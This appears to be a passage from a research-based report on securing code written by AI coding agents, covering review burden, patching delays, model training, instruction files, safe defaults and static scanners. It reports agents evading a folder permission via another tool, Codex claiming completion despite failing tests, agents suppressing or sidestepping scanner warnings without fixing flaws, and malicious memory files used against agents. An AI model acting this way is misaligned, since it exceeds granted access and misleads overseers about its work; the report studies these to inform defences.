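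A reviewer would have to read the 1,009,272 lines that the final change added. Suppose a careful reader covers 400 lines an hour, though this may be optimistic for code where a mistake in handling memory can be exploitable.

1,009,272 / 400 ≈ 2,523 hours

Finishing in the same 11 days would take 29 people reading for eight hours every day, or 58 people at 200 lines an hour. Reading only as many lines as the original program had would still take about 1,339 hours at the faster rate. Sumner puts the cost of the port at around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, including the AI reviews. Having people read the result once would cost the same amount again if reviewers cost $65 an hour.

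Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on other checks. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed every change and looked for reasons it was wrong. The finished port also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks on some platforms. Claude Code began running on the new version on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code in July and found good evidence that it was running on the new version.

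By July, the team knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced and had fixed them all. Each had got past the AI reviewers and the tests. One crashed the program when it read certain text with an odd number of bytes, so an attacker might have been able to crash a server that accepts such text. Nineteen is low for a million lines, but it includes only the problems that people had found within two months.

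Bun was also an unusually easy case because the old program defined the right answer for every input and the tests already existed. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature usually has neither, so Bun's result doesn't show that a team can safely skip human reading elsewhere. But people reading line by line can't keep up with agents at full speed. At Bun's peak of 1,300 lines a minute, keeping pace would have taken 195 people, each reading 400 lines an hour.

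### Repairing and deploying

In May, Anthropic reported that serious bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only bugs already patched, which at the time were 75 of the 530 High or Critical ones reported, so it left out the slow repairs.

The later totals give a better idea of the delay. Maintainers had patched 629 findings by 2 November. Even if all of those patches had fixed bugs from the 1,596 reported by 22 May, 967 of those bugs (61%) would still have been open more than five months later. Some of these reports were probably mistaken or too minor to fix, and maintainers may have repaired others without Anthropic noticing. Still, the typical repair time across all reports is much longer than two weeks. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

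Companies seem to repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with about three a day for the open-source reports. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic doesn't say how many customers that figure covers and has a product to sell. It offers the plausible explanation that a company can assign repairs to its own staff, while open-source repairs often depend on volunteers who first have to receive and understand a stranger's report. A team that runs agents on its own code is more like these companies, provided that someone on the team understands the code well enough to approve the repair.

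A fix protects users only once it is running. A company that hosts its own web application can deploy one within minutes. If customers install the software themselves, each of them has to apply the update, and they have more updates to apply than before. Microsoft's monthly security update covered 622 vulnerabilities in July 2026, about three times the previous record of 206 in June, according to CyberScoop (2026). Tenable (2026), a security company that contributed data to Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, describes a significant increase in the number of flaws that organizations must patch because attackers already use them. This increase means more work for the people who test and install patches, though it doesn't necessarily slow patching.

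### How much time attackers leave

A backlog matters most if attackers find a flaw before the team gets to it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analysed 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For about 23% of the vulnerabilities, that evidence dated from on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025.

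Among flaws that attackers exploit, half are now attacked within 80 days. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) wrongly reports this figure as applying to all flaws. The number of newly exploited flaws equalled only about 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same six months.

It is less certain that attackers are speeding up. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within a month, much as in 2024 and 2025. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% from the previous six months, which gave attackers more new flaws to choose from and could alone lower the median. But Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The two companies count different things, and their figures together don't settle the question.

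For defenders, the share of flaws with no warning matters more than the median. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days for especially dangerous flaws, such as those that attackers already use or can exploit automatically. A team with a 17-day triage queue would miss that deadline before starting the repair.

VulnCheck also measures time from when someone publishes a CVE, and flaws in a company's own web application rarely get one. Attackers can start looking for those flaws as soon as the code goes live, so 80 days is not a safe grace period for triage.

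### Whether a long queue means more risk

Most flaws never come under attack, so a growing count of findings may be a poor measure of danger. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, Garrity could confirm attacks on 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing had produced 126 published CVEs from its first 23,019 findings, about one in 183. Attackers had used one of those CVEs, an SQL injection flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let anyone read the database without logging in. By November, the project had produced 230 CVEs from 37,966 findings, or one in 165.

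Both figures describe flaws that AI found, mostly in established software. They don't measure how often attackers exploit flaws that agents write. The low share of CVEs doesn't mean the remaining findings were false. Most are still waiting for review, some maintainers release a fix without requesting a CVE, and others are holding back details until users have had time to update.

The exploitation rate may be low partly because defenders acted. When a researcher reports a flaw privately and the maintainer fixes it before publication, attackers have less to gain from it. Until someone finds a flaw that an agent wrote, maintainers can't protect users this way. Evidence of attacks also tends to arrive months or years late, so the count of 14 will probably grow.

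The objection is still right that 30 more findings a day need not mean 30 more dangers. If analysts could reliably pick out the few that matter and deal with those first, the rest of the queue could grow with little harm. That depends on good severity ratings, and the ones in Project Glasswing are not very helpful. Among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as High or Critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. With nine in ten findings rated High or Critical, sorting by Claude's ratings barely changes the order of the queue. Garrity also cites the developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five findings from Mythos. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

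A team is therefore better off tracking how long serious findings wait than how many findings it has. The most useful number is the age of the oldest serious finding in internet-facing code that nobody has yet assessed. If that age rises week after week, checking is falling behind, even if the total number of findings is steady. The team should also count merged changes that no person commented on, because the company that He and colleagues studied kept up its pace of merging by letting that number grow. To estimate what the scanner misses, the team can plant known flaws in a test copy of the code and see how many it reports.

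## Setting up agents to write fewer flaws

Preventing a flaw saves the work of triaging and repairing it. Before an agent starts work, a team can choose the agent's model, clean up the code it will imitate, give it security instructions, supply libraries that make some flaws hard to write, and limit what it may change.

### Choosing a model

Teams often choose a model by how well it completes tasks, which can lead them to pick one that writes less secure code. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, for example, Kimi-K3 wrote the most working code but the least code that both worked and resisted the benchmark's attacks.

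Even the best pairing of agent and model still writes a lot of flawed code. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SecureVibeBench, a benchmark in which five agents were tested with five models on 105 C/C++ tasks. The best pairing produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

The harness seems to matter less than the model, at least for small tasks. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested one open model, Qwen3.6-35B, in Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code. Between 80% and 82% of the working code was secure with each harness.

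A team can test candidate models on its own past vulnerabilities, but small tests are noisy. If one model secures 25% of tasks and another 20%, the standard error of the difference with 50 tasks each is about eight points, so the worse model will often come out ahead. Each model needs about 560 tasks for a five-point gap to be twice its standard error. Few teams have that many, so a private test can rule out a much worse model but can't rank the top few. The team also has to repeat the test whenever the vendor replaces the model.

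### Training a model to look for hidden risks

A team that uses an open-weight model can also train it further. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen 3.5 35B in *SecureVibe*, after studying how secure runs differ from insecure ones.

A comparison of Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes used the same harness for both and included only tasks where both models wrote working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it, and tended to stop once the code worked.

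The researchers then looked at 166 working solutions, all by GPT-5.6 Sol. Runs were more likely to pass the security tests if the agent planned for the task's specific vulnerability (correlation 0.29), wrote a protection against it (0.47) or tested for it (0.20). When the researchers counted security testing of any kind, the correlation was −0.19. An agent that runs many security checks may be checking the wrong thing. However, agents may also run more irrelevant checks on harder tasks, and some labels may be wrong because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled its own runs.

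The first stage of training used 1,648 examples of four tasks, all produced by a larger model, MiniMax M2.7. The researchers kept only the examples in which it succeeded.

| Training task | Examples | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality-focused coding | 505 | Build a feature from an ordinary description |
| Security-focused coding | 938 | Build a feature when told which weakness to avoid |
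| Security planning | 95 | Name the likely weakness from the description alone |
| Security testing | 110 | Write a test that fails on vulnerable code and passes on secure code |

On AutoBaxBench, a set of web backends, the four-task mixture raised the share of secure working code from 18.5% to 32.2%. A similar number of coding examples without the planning and testing tasks raised it to only 24.1%.

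The second stage had two versions. In the first, reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and receives a reward for each attempt:

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No change submitted | −1 |
| A change that cannot be applied to the code | −0.75 |
| Code that fails its functional tests | −0.5 |
| Code that works but fails the security tests | 0.5 |
| Code that passes both | 1 |

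Training then compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write similar code again. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Their advantages are about 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61, so training still slightly encourages the two insecure programs because the broken one scored lower. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the insecure programs get advantages of −1. If all four attempts work but are insecure, their rewards are equal and training discards the group.

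This method needs a fair number of fully successful attempts. About 30% of attempts on AutoBaxBench earned the full reward, but only 15% on PatchEval-Gen, a set of features for existing projects.

The other version, hint-guided training, adds a training signal that doesn't depend on success. The same model serves as both student and teacher. Both see the ordinary task, but the teacher also sees hints about the vulnerability. As the student writes the code, training moves the student's probabilities for each word fragment towards the teacher's, so the student learns to act as if it had the hints.

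A hint that only named the weakness class barely improved security. The hints that worked gave concrete attack inputs and the safe response to them. The models apparently have general knowledge of path traversal but don't use it to identify how it could happen in the code they are writing.

The most interesting results come from tasks whose weakness classes were absent from the training data.

| Version of Qwen 3.5 35B | SusVibes (78 tasks): works | SusVibes: works and is secure | BaxBench (140 tasks): works | BaxBench: works and is secure |
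|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5% | 7.7% | 31.4% | 10.7% |
| After the four tasks | 30.8% | 12.8% | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| With rewards added | 33.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| With hints added | 38.5% | 19.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |

Hint-guided training added 11.5 points on SusVibes, or nine more tasks out of 78. Much of this gain came from writing more code that works, but the secure share of working code also rose, from 38% to 50%. On BaxBench, the model trained with hints built more working backends, but the share that were secure stayed at 34%. Training with rewards raised that share to 45%.

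The "unseen" classes were also unseen only in the sense that their exact class numbers were missing from the training data. One of them, dangerous file uploads, resembles path traversal, which was included.

The model wrote working code less often after hint-guided training than after the four-task version, with functional success falling from 62.0% to 60.0% on PatchEval-Gen and from 47.7% to 46.8% on AutoBaxBench. Both drops are within the variation between runs, and both results are still above the untrained model's. The researchers think the hints made the model focus too much on security. Every trained version beat the untrained model on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, by up to 4.1 points, so general coding ability did not suffer.

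The scores on PatchEval-Gen and AutoBaxBench are less trustworthy than those on the other two benchmarks, because the model may have been trained on the test tasks. The paper describes these tasks (100 and 420 respectively) as held out, but its appendix gives the same task counts for the second stage of training.

The study trained one 35B model in one harness, and larger models may have less to gain. The training ran on eight high-end GPUs and needed hundreds of tasks with both functional and security tests. For most teams, the practical way to use SecureVibe is to ask vendors whether they train their models for security in a similar way.

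### Cleaning the code the agent will copy

Sun and colleagues found that agents imitate similar code in the repository. Fixing that code therefore makes new code safer, even if the prompt never mentions security. The team can start with code that does the same job as the next feature, such as existing upload handlers before a new import feature. If there is no good example of a risky job the agents often do, someone can write one and review it carefully.

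Finding and fixing old flaws takes people time, and it can only help prevent weaknesses that the new code could share with the old. For example, an agent can't learn which users are allowed to issue refunds by reading a secure upload handler.

### Writing security instructions

If a team puts security rules in its instruction file, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, developers don't have to remember to mention security. But *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files in which only 14.8% had any security content.

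Controlled studies of security instructions have had mixed results. In the most detailed study, Guo and colleagues chose tasks on which agents often made a particular mistake and varied how specific the advice in the prompt was.

| Advice given | Runs with working but vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 secure coding principles from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance | 24.2% |
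| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Advice written for the task itself | 6.9% |

Only the last two kinds of advice made a statistically clear difference. The weak result for the reminder seems to conflict with the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, where one sentence helped three of four models a lot. The likely reason is that all the agents here ran on Qwen3.6-35B, a small model. A stronger model may be better at turning general advice into a specific check.

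The rewritten principles say where the rule applies and what must be true there. Guo and colleagues later added what must stay allowed, because agents can follow a security rule by rejecting valid input. For the YAML importer, such a rule might read:

```text
When code reads YAML that a user supplied:
- Use SafeConstructor. Never use the default parser.
- Ordinary settings files must still load.
```

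This fits the advice from OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source security, to keep instructions "concise, specific, and actionable".

Agents didn't write good rules for themselves. After fixing a vulnerability, none of them recorded the lesson unprompted, and in a new session they made the same type of mistake about as often as agents that had never seen it. When asked, they usually wrote a note, but it made a clear difference only on close variants of the same task.

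PRECEPT automates the rule writing. It runs the agent on 507 small Python tasks, checks whether each failure involved a rule that was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict, and drafts a change. It keeps the change only if fresh runs suggest that it helps and the share of working code is not clearly more than three points below the level without rules. On new tasks, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 37–42% to 48–51%, and almost all the working code was secure. Neither the published principles that PRECEPT started from nor a reminder gave a significant gain on those tasks.

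Learning one set of rules took 56 to 71 rounds, which adds up to tens of thousands of agent runs. Even with all that testing, one rule did harm by having the agent fill in text templates with a Python function that misread templates whose blanks were written with double braces. Runs in which the agent opened the rule failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for the others.

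More importantly, none of this helped in real repositories, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. On 48 SusVibes tasks, only 10.5% to 13.5% of working code was secure, whichever rules the agent had. A typical run made 108 tool calls, compared with nine on the small tasks, so most edits came long after the agent had last read a rule. About half of the tasks that stayed insecure also required knowing how the particular project enforces security, which general rules can't supply.

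Cisco's test of its own CodeGuard rules gave a better result. In the test, described in thomas-bartlett's *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, GPT-5 answered 2,717 coding prompts with and without access to 22 rules. With the rules, scanner findings fell 36%, from 415 to 264. But nobody tested whether the code still worked. In the article's main example, the task was to write code that rebuilds an object from data in a request. With the rules, GPT-5 used JSON instead of Python's `pickle`, which can run code hidden in the data. JSON is safer, but a client that still sends `pickle` data will get an error.

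Rules can also break code by conflicting with the task. In a preregistered trial, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gave four agents a 278-word rules file and a set of small web projects. One rule told agents to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added these keys where the task had not asked for them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

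In 11 steps, Codex reported the work complete even though it had failed most of the hidden tests. These steps came from only four projects, and the tests reflect Dhuri's own reading of the two rules. The trial couldn't show a security benefit because the agents wrote no real bugs, with or without the file, of the types it checked for.

Agents trust these files, so an attacker might edit one. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested malicious files on 36 tasks. The change in the share of secure code ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Eight points is about three of the 36 tasks, so this is weak evidence that such files are harmless. Some agents recognised the file as an attack and wrote vulnerable code anyway. A change to an instruction file therefore needs human review, like any other sensitive change.

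### Supplying safer libraries and languages

A safe default is a secure option that applies unless the agent chooses another. Safe defaults work best when leaving something out causes an error that an ordinary test can catch, because agents are good at fixing such errors.

Parameterised database queries are the classic case. An agent can build a query by pasting in what the user typed, or pass the value separately:

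```python
# Unsafe: the input can change the query
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{name}'")

# Safe: the database treats the input only as a value
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s", (name,))
```

Many database libraries accept queries with user input inserted into the text as well as queries that pass the input separately as parameters, so an agent can still write the unsafe form. A team can supply its own database function that takes only fixed query text and have the build reject direct calls to the library. Parameters can't stand for table or column names, so a feature that lets users choose a column to sort by needs a list of permitted names. Parameters also don't stop a query from returning another customer's orders.

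Access control should refuse every request by default until a rule allows it. In one of the applications Deng and colleagues audited, an agent had left 11 addresses open. With this default, those addresses would not have worked until somebody wrote a rule for them, and a functional test would have caught the problem.

The risk is that an agent will repair the error by giving everyone access. The always-true database rule that could pass Lovable's scan does this. A team can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve any new access rule.

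Data loaders can be safe in the same way. If the importer project had offered only a YAML loader that can't create arbitrary classes, Kimi-K3 would have had to take extra steps to write the flaw. Projects with old files that rely on the dangerous feature would need to convert them, however, and a safe loader doesn't limit where an archive's files end up.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent ordinary code from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. The OpenSC flaw that GPT-5.6 Sol copied could not have corrupted memory in one of these languages.

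Google's Android team has published the best-known results of making this change. It moved most new development to memory-safe languages and left much of the old C and C++ code in place. In 2024 it reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. People rather than agents wrote most of that code, and other improvements may have helped, but the results are still strong evidence because memory-safe languages are designed to prevent this type of flaw.

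Memory-safe languages help web applications less. Only 24 of the 150 vulnerabilities in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (16%) were memory-safety flaws. Rust also lets programmers switch off some protections in marked blocks. Programs in a safe language can still crash, as Bun did on certain text after it was translated to Rust.

None of these defaults can supply a missing business rule. Suppose a shop should never refund more than the customer paid. An agent can write the refund feature in Rust, with parameterised queries and a login check, and still let a customer request a refund of ten times the price. No library includes that limit, so someone has to state it and test it.

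### Limiting what the agent may change

A team can keep an agent from breaking the login code by not letting the agent edit it. The team can block some files completely, such as the automation that deploys the software, and require a named person to approve changes to others, such as access rules and instruction files.

These limits have to come from software outside the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user reports of agents editing files and saving changes that written rules had forbidden. In one report, a permission setting blocked a folder of credentials, but the agent read it with a different tool. The reports are unverified and can't show how often this happens, but they are a good reason to enforce limits through the operating system or the repository as well as the harness.

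Limits on which files an agent may edit interrupt work when legitimate features need changes to protected files. They also don't prevent flaws in the files the agent may edit. A new page that doesn't call the protected login code is as dangerous as a change to that code. Smaller changes are easier to review, but splitting a large change into ten doesn't reduce the number of flaws in it.

### What still helps when nobody mentions security

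The studies used different tasks and models, so their gains can't be ranked against each other, except for those in the first two rows below, which both come from Sun and colleagues' C/C++ tasks.

| Measure | Share of code that works and is secure | Helps if the user never mentions security? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean surrounding code (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42% to 91% | Yes |
| One-sentence reminder beside flawed code (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42% to 68% | Only if an instruction file or the harness adds it |
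| PRECEPT's rules on small Python tasks (Qwen3.6-35B) | 37–42% to 48–51% | Yes, if the harness tells the agent to read them |
| PRECEPT's rules in real repositories (same model) | No clear change | No benefit found |
| SecureVibe with hints, SusVibes tasks with unseen weaknesses (Qwen 3.5 35B) | 8% to 19% | Probably, but not cleanly tested |

SecureVibe's result is uncertain because its training prompts included a line asking for good security practice. The model may have learned to respond to that line, so the gain could be smaller without it.

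Gains from different measures can overlap. In the same study, secure neighbouring code added little or no benefit when agents building new backends already had the reminder and an instruction to follow the existing style.

For developers who never mention security, the most dependable measures are clean example code, safe defaults and enforced limits, because these don't rely on the prompt. A short instruction file is also cheap to add, and in Dhuri's trial it raised the cost of a three-step task with Claude Code by about three cents. The team should run its functional tests with and without the file before adopting it, because the same file lowered Codex's score by a third.

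## Placing rule-based scanners in the agent's workflow

Scanners that apply fixed rules can find some of the flaws that prevention leaves in the code, and they take only seconds or minutes. However, they miss many flaws in generated code and raise many false alarms, so a team has to decide where to run them and what an agent may do with the results.

### Following one value through a program

Suppose an agent writes a page that lets a shop's staff search for orders by customer name:

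```python
def search_orders():
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

A scanner's rule lists sources, where an attacker's data can enter, and sinks, where that data can do harm. The request parameter is a source, so the scanner marks `name` as tainted. The next line puts `name` into the longer string `query`, so `query` is tainted too. The last line passes `query` to the database call, which is a sink, so the scanner reports a possible SQL injection.

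Following the step from `name` to `query` requires taint tracking, which follows anything derived from the original value. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that normal data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, so the analysis would lose track of the name once the name became part of the query.

A sanitiser is code that makes tainted data harmless, such as a function that escapes quotation marks. If the name goes through a sanitiser before it reaches the query, the scanner reports nothing. According to Semgrep's documentation, any expression that matches the rule's sanitiser pattern counts as clean. The scanner will therefore miss a real flaw if the rule lists a function that does nothing, and raise a false alarm if the rule leaves out a function that works.

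### Matching patterns and tracking data

A basic Semgrep rule resembles the code it searches for, such as any SQL text with a variable inserted into it. Such a rule runs quickly, but it can't distinguish a customer's input from a table name that the developers chose. CodeQL converts the code base into a database that describes how values move through the program, then searches it. GitHub warns that following data through a whole program takes more time than following it within one function.

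The two tools overlap, because Semgrep also has taint rules. The free version applies them to one function at a time, and Trail of Bits, a security company, lists this inability to follow data across files as a limitation. The difference would matter if the agent had built and run the query in a separate file:

| Code | Simple pattern rule | Taint rule within one function | Taint tracking across files |
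|---|---|---|---|
| Request parameter and database call in one function | Reports the flaw | Reports the flaw | Reports the flaw |
| Query and database call moved to another file | Reports the flaw | Misses it | Reports the flaw |
| Variable holds fixed text that the developers wrote | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Semgrep's paid version can follow data across files in some languages, and the company recommends at least 8 GB of memory per processor core for this. CodeQL can't analyze a library function whose source code is unavailable, so somebody has to describe that function in a rule.

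### Why a missing permission check triggers no rule

An agent could fix the SQL injection and still write this:

```python
def get_order(order_id):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))
```

The query is safe from injection, but any customer can read anyone's order by changing the number. A scanner has no dangerous pattern to match, and the same code would be correct for a public product catalogue. To report the flaw, the scanner would need a rule that each order is private to one customer.

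*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) lists missing authorization checks among the flaws that pattern-based rules cannot detect. The gap is serious because access control was the largest category of flaw in Deng and colleagues' audit of agent-built applications.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) ran CodeQL on Python code that seven AI tools wrote for tasks covering 12 weakness classes. CodeQL found no instances of six of the classes, including missing authentication and SQL injection. It has a rule for SQL injection, so for some classes it may have found nothing because the code didn't have the flaw.

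A team can partly close the gap if its code follows a convention. If every function that answers a web request must begin with a `@requires_permission` line, a short custom rule can report any function without one. That rule would still accept a line that names the wrong permission.

### Accuracy on generated code

A scanner can get the overall share of insecure programs right while being wrong about many individual programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human reviewers on 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o had written, criticised and revised. One reviewer checked every sample and a second independently checked 108, with very high agreement. The reviewers looked only for the one weakness class that each task was meant to provoke.

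The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure and CodeQL 80%, but only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers' verdicts. A tool that called every sample secure would also have matched 61% of the time.

Recall and precision (the share of flagged samples that are vulnerable) are more informative. The sample counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the study's rounded rates.

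| | Semgrep | CodeQL | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 54% | 34% | 30% |
| Precision | 52% | 67% | 76% |
| Vulnerable samples flagged | 227 | 143 | 126 |
| Secure samples flagged | 210 | 70 | 40 |
| Vulnerable samples missed | 194 | 278 | 295 |

Semgrep's total is close to the true count because its 194 misses and 210 false alarms nearly cancel out. Accepting a report from either Semgrep or a second scanner would catch only about 17 more vulnerable samples than Semgrep alone, and would also raise about 30 more false alarms.

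The study's numbers aren't fully consistent. Its recall and precision imply that Semgrep agreed with the human reviewers about 63% of the time and CodeQL about 68%, which reverses the order the study reports. We therefore can't tell which tool was closer to the reviewers' verdicts, but both made far too many mistakes to be used alone.

Recall also depends heavily on the type of flaw, so a vendor could report a high or low figure by choosing the test set. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and the Python scanner Bandit on working programs written by three models. On SecEvalPlus, a set of small tasks whose flaws often have no recognisable pattern, the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because scanners flag their solutions, they flagged 80% to 94%.

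### Code that passes the scan and fails under attack

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested what scanners miss by attacking code that had passed a scan. They first ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets. Together, the tools flagged 701 samples and found nothing in the other 654.

An agent running GPT-5.4-nano then read each clean file five times and kept a suspected weakness if it appeared in at least three readings. This produced 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. A second agent, using the same model, wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers, again five times for each suspected weakness. It confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed the scan. Counting partial successes raises this to 95 files, or 14.5%.

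Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary code is exploitable after a clean scan, because 106 of the 120 confirmed cases came from RedCode, a dataset that tests how agents handle risky code. In SecurityEval, which is closer to ordinary programming tasks, the agent confirmed only two of 37 suspicions. The agents also never attacked files they did not suspect, so more flaws may remain.

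The confirmations also vary in value. Almost half involved exhausting a machine's resources or using predictable random numbers. The agent confirmed all 29 suspicions about random numbers, perhaps because it is much easier to show that a generator is predictable than to exploit it to break into something. The six confirmed cases of missing authorization are more worrying, since neither scanner had reported that weakness class anywhere in the collection.

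The scan of all 1,355 files took 77 seconds, while the two agents needed 28.7 hours and 96 million tokens for their part. A team can run the scan on every change, but it will probably want to reserve the attacks for risky changes.

### Inside the loop, on the pull request, or on a schedule

| | Inside the agent's loop | On each pull request | Whole code base on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Must be fast, because the agent waits | Minutes are usually acceptable | Hours are acceptable |
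| Context | The agent still has the task and its recent work in view | The change together with the code it will join | All the code, including parts nobody has touched for years |
| What it can miss | Changes made outside that harness | Flaws in unchanged code | Nothing extra, but it may report a flaw after release |

A scan inside the agent's loop saves the most human work, because the agent can fix a flaw before anyone has to triage it. Copilot's agent has run CodeQL on its own code since October 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). The checks are free and on by default.

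The pull request still needs its own scan because that scan also covers changes by people and by agents on developers' laptops, and the team can keep its settings where the agent can't change them. The scheduled scan applies new rules to old code and can catch a dangerous combination of two changes that were harmless separately.

### What happened when models received the findings

Lunghi and colleagues tested how well models use a scanner's reports. A harness ran Semgrep after every line the model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, the harness deleted the flagged code, added the alert in one of two ways, and let the model continue from an earlier point. One method inserted the message into the code as a comment beginning "I will avoid this issue". The other, called Steering, added the message, the weakness class and a recommended fix to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore the recommendation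 if it conflicted with the task.

The study compared these methods with three others that repeatedly rewrite a finished program, using three models and three sets of Python tasks. Only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, clearly benefited. Its results on RiskyPy show the trade-off:

| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy | No feedback | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 96.3% | 82.2% |
| Secure | 54.3% | 77.6% |
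| Works and is secure | 52.5% | 64.4% |
| Works and neither scanner flags it | 10.0% | 57.1% |

The share of good programs rose by 47 percentage points when measured by the scanners, but by only 12 when measured independently. A team that judges scanner feedback by counting scanner alerts will therefore greatly overestimate its value. The independent measure is also uncertain because the judge was a language model. The model agreed with each of two human experts on just over 70% of a sample, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%.

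Asking the same model to criticise and revise its work without a scanner raised the combined score almost as much, to 63.5%. That used 18 times as many output tokens as writing the code once, compared with 1.7 times for Steering. Steering still took nearly ten times as long, mostly because the scanner ran after every line.

Results varied widely between rules. For each program in which a rule interrupted DeepSeek, the researchers compared the final code with what the model had written without feedback:

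| What the rule flags | Cases | Insecure program became secure | Working program broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text as code with `eval` | 33 | 21 | 0 |
| Loading data with `pickle` | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Using Python's standard XML parser | 99 | 30 | 2 |
| Running commands through a shell | 45 | 4 | 5 |
| Requesting an address computed at run time | 73 | 2 | 5 |
| Making a server reachable from outside | 78 | 0 | 18 |

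In most of the other cases, the alert remained or the program had been secure to begin with. The two older Qwen2.5 models did worse, especially when a fix meant reorganising the code. For `eval`, the larger of them secured two of 63 programs and broke 23. Replacing the XML parser, a simple substitution, was the only fix that helped more than one model.

The last row comes from BaxBench, where the specification requires the server to accept outside connections. Semgrep flags that setting. Together, the three models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, despite the instruction to put the task first. The share of DeepSeek's BaxBench programs that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. A team should remove alerts that contradict the task before the model receives them, since telling it to ignore them didn't work.

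False alarms therefore do different damage with agents than with people. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* that developers routinely dismiss findings they can't interpret, which at least leaves working code unchanged.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) reports much better results from feedback. Claude Code agents worked on 25 pull requests with planted violations of project rules, such as a forbidden dependency between two parts of a program. When a commercial checker reported where each violation was and what the repair should achieve, the share of runs with a working repair rose from 46% to 90% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and by similar amounts for a smaller and a larger model.

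The quality of the findings probably explains much of the difference. Wynter's checker found all 31 planted violations, while roughly half of the working programs flagged in RiskyPy were secure. The Claude models may also be better at acting on advice. Wynter works for the company that sells the checker, and most of the violations weren't security flaws, so the size of the gain may not carry over. Nine free scanners found only eight of the 31 violations, because most of the violations broke rules specific to one project, which no general rule set includes.

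### Edits that silence a warning

An agent told to clear a warning can do so without removing the flaw. The simplest way is to suppress the warning. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes two ways to do this in SonarQube, another scanner. A `//NOSONAR` comment hides every warning on its line. An annotation on a class hides every warning of one type in that class, and may also hide warnings about code added later.

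Agents can also rewrite the flagged line in a form that the rule doesn't match. In Lunghi and colleagues' RiskyPy runs, 8.6% to 12.1% of cases ended with the alert gone and a working program that was still insecure. This range is an upper limit on how often agents removed the alert without fixing the flaw it flagged, because some of those programs had a second, unrelated flaw.

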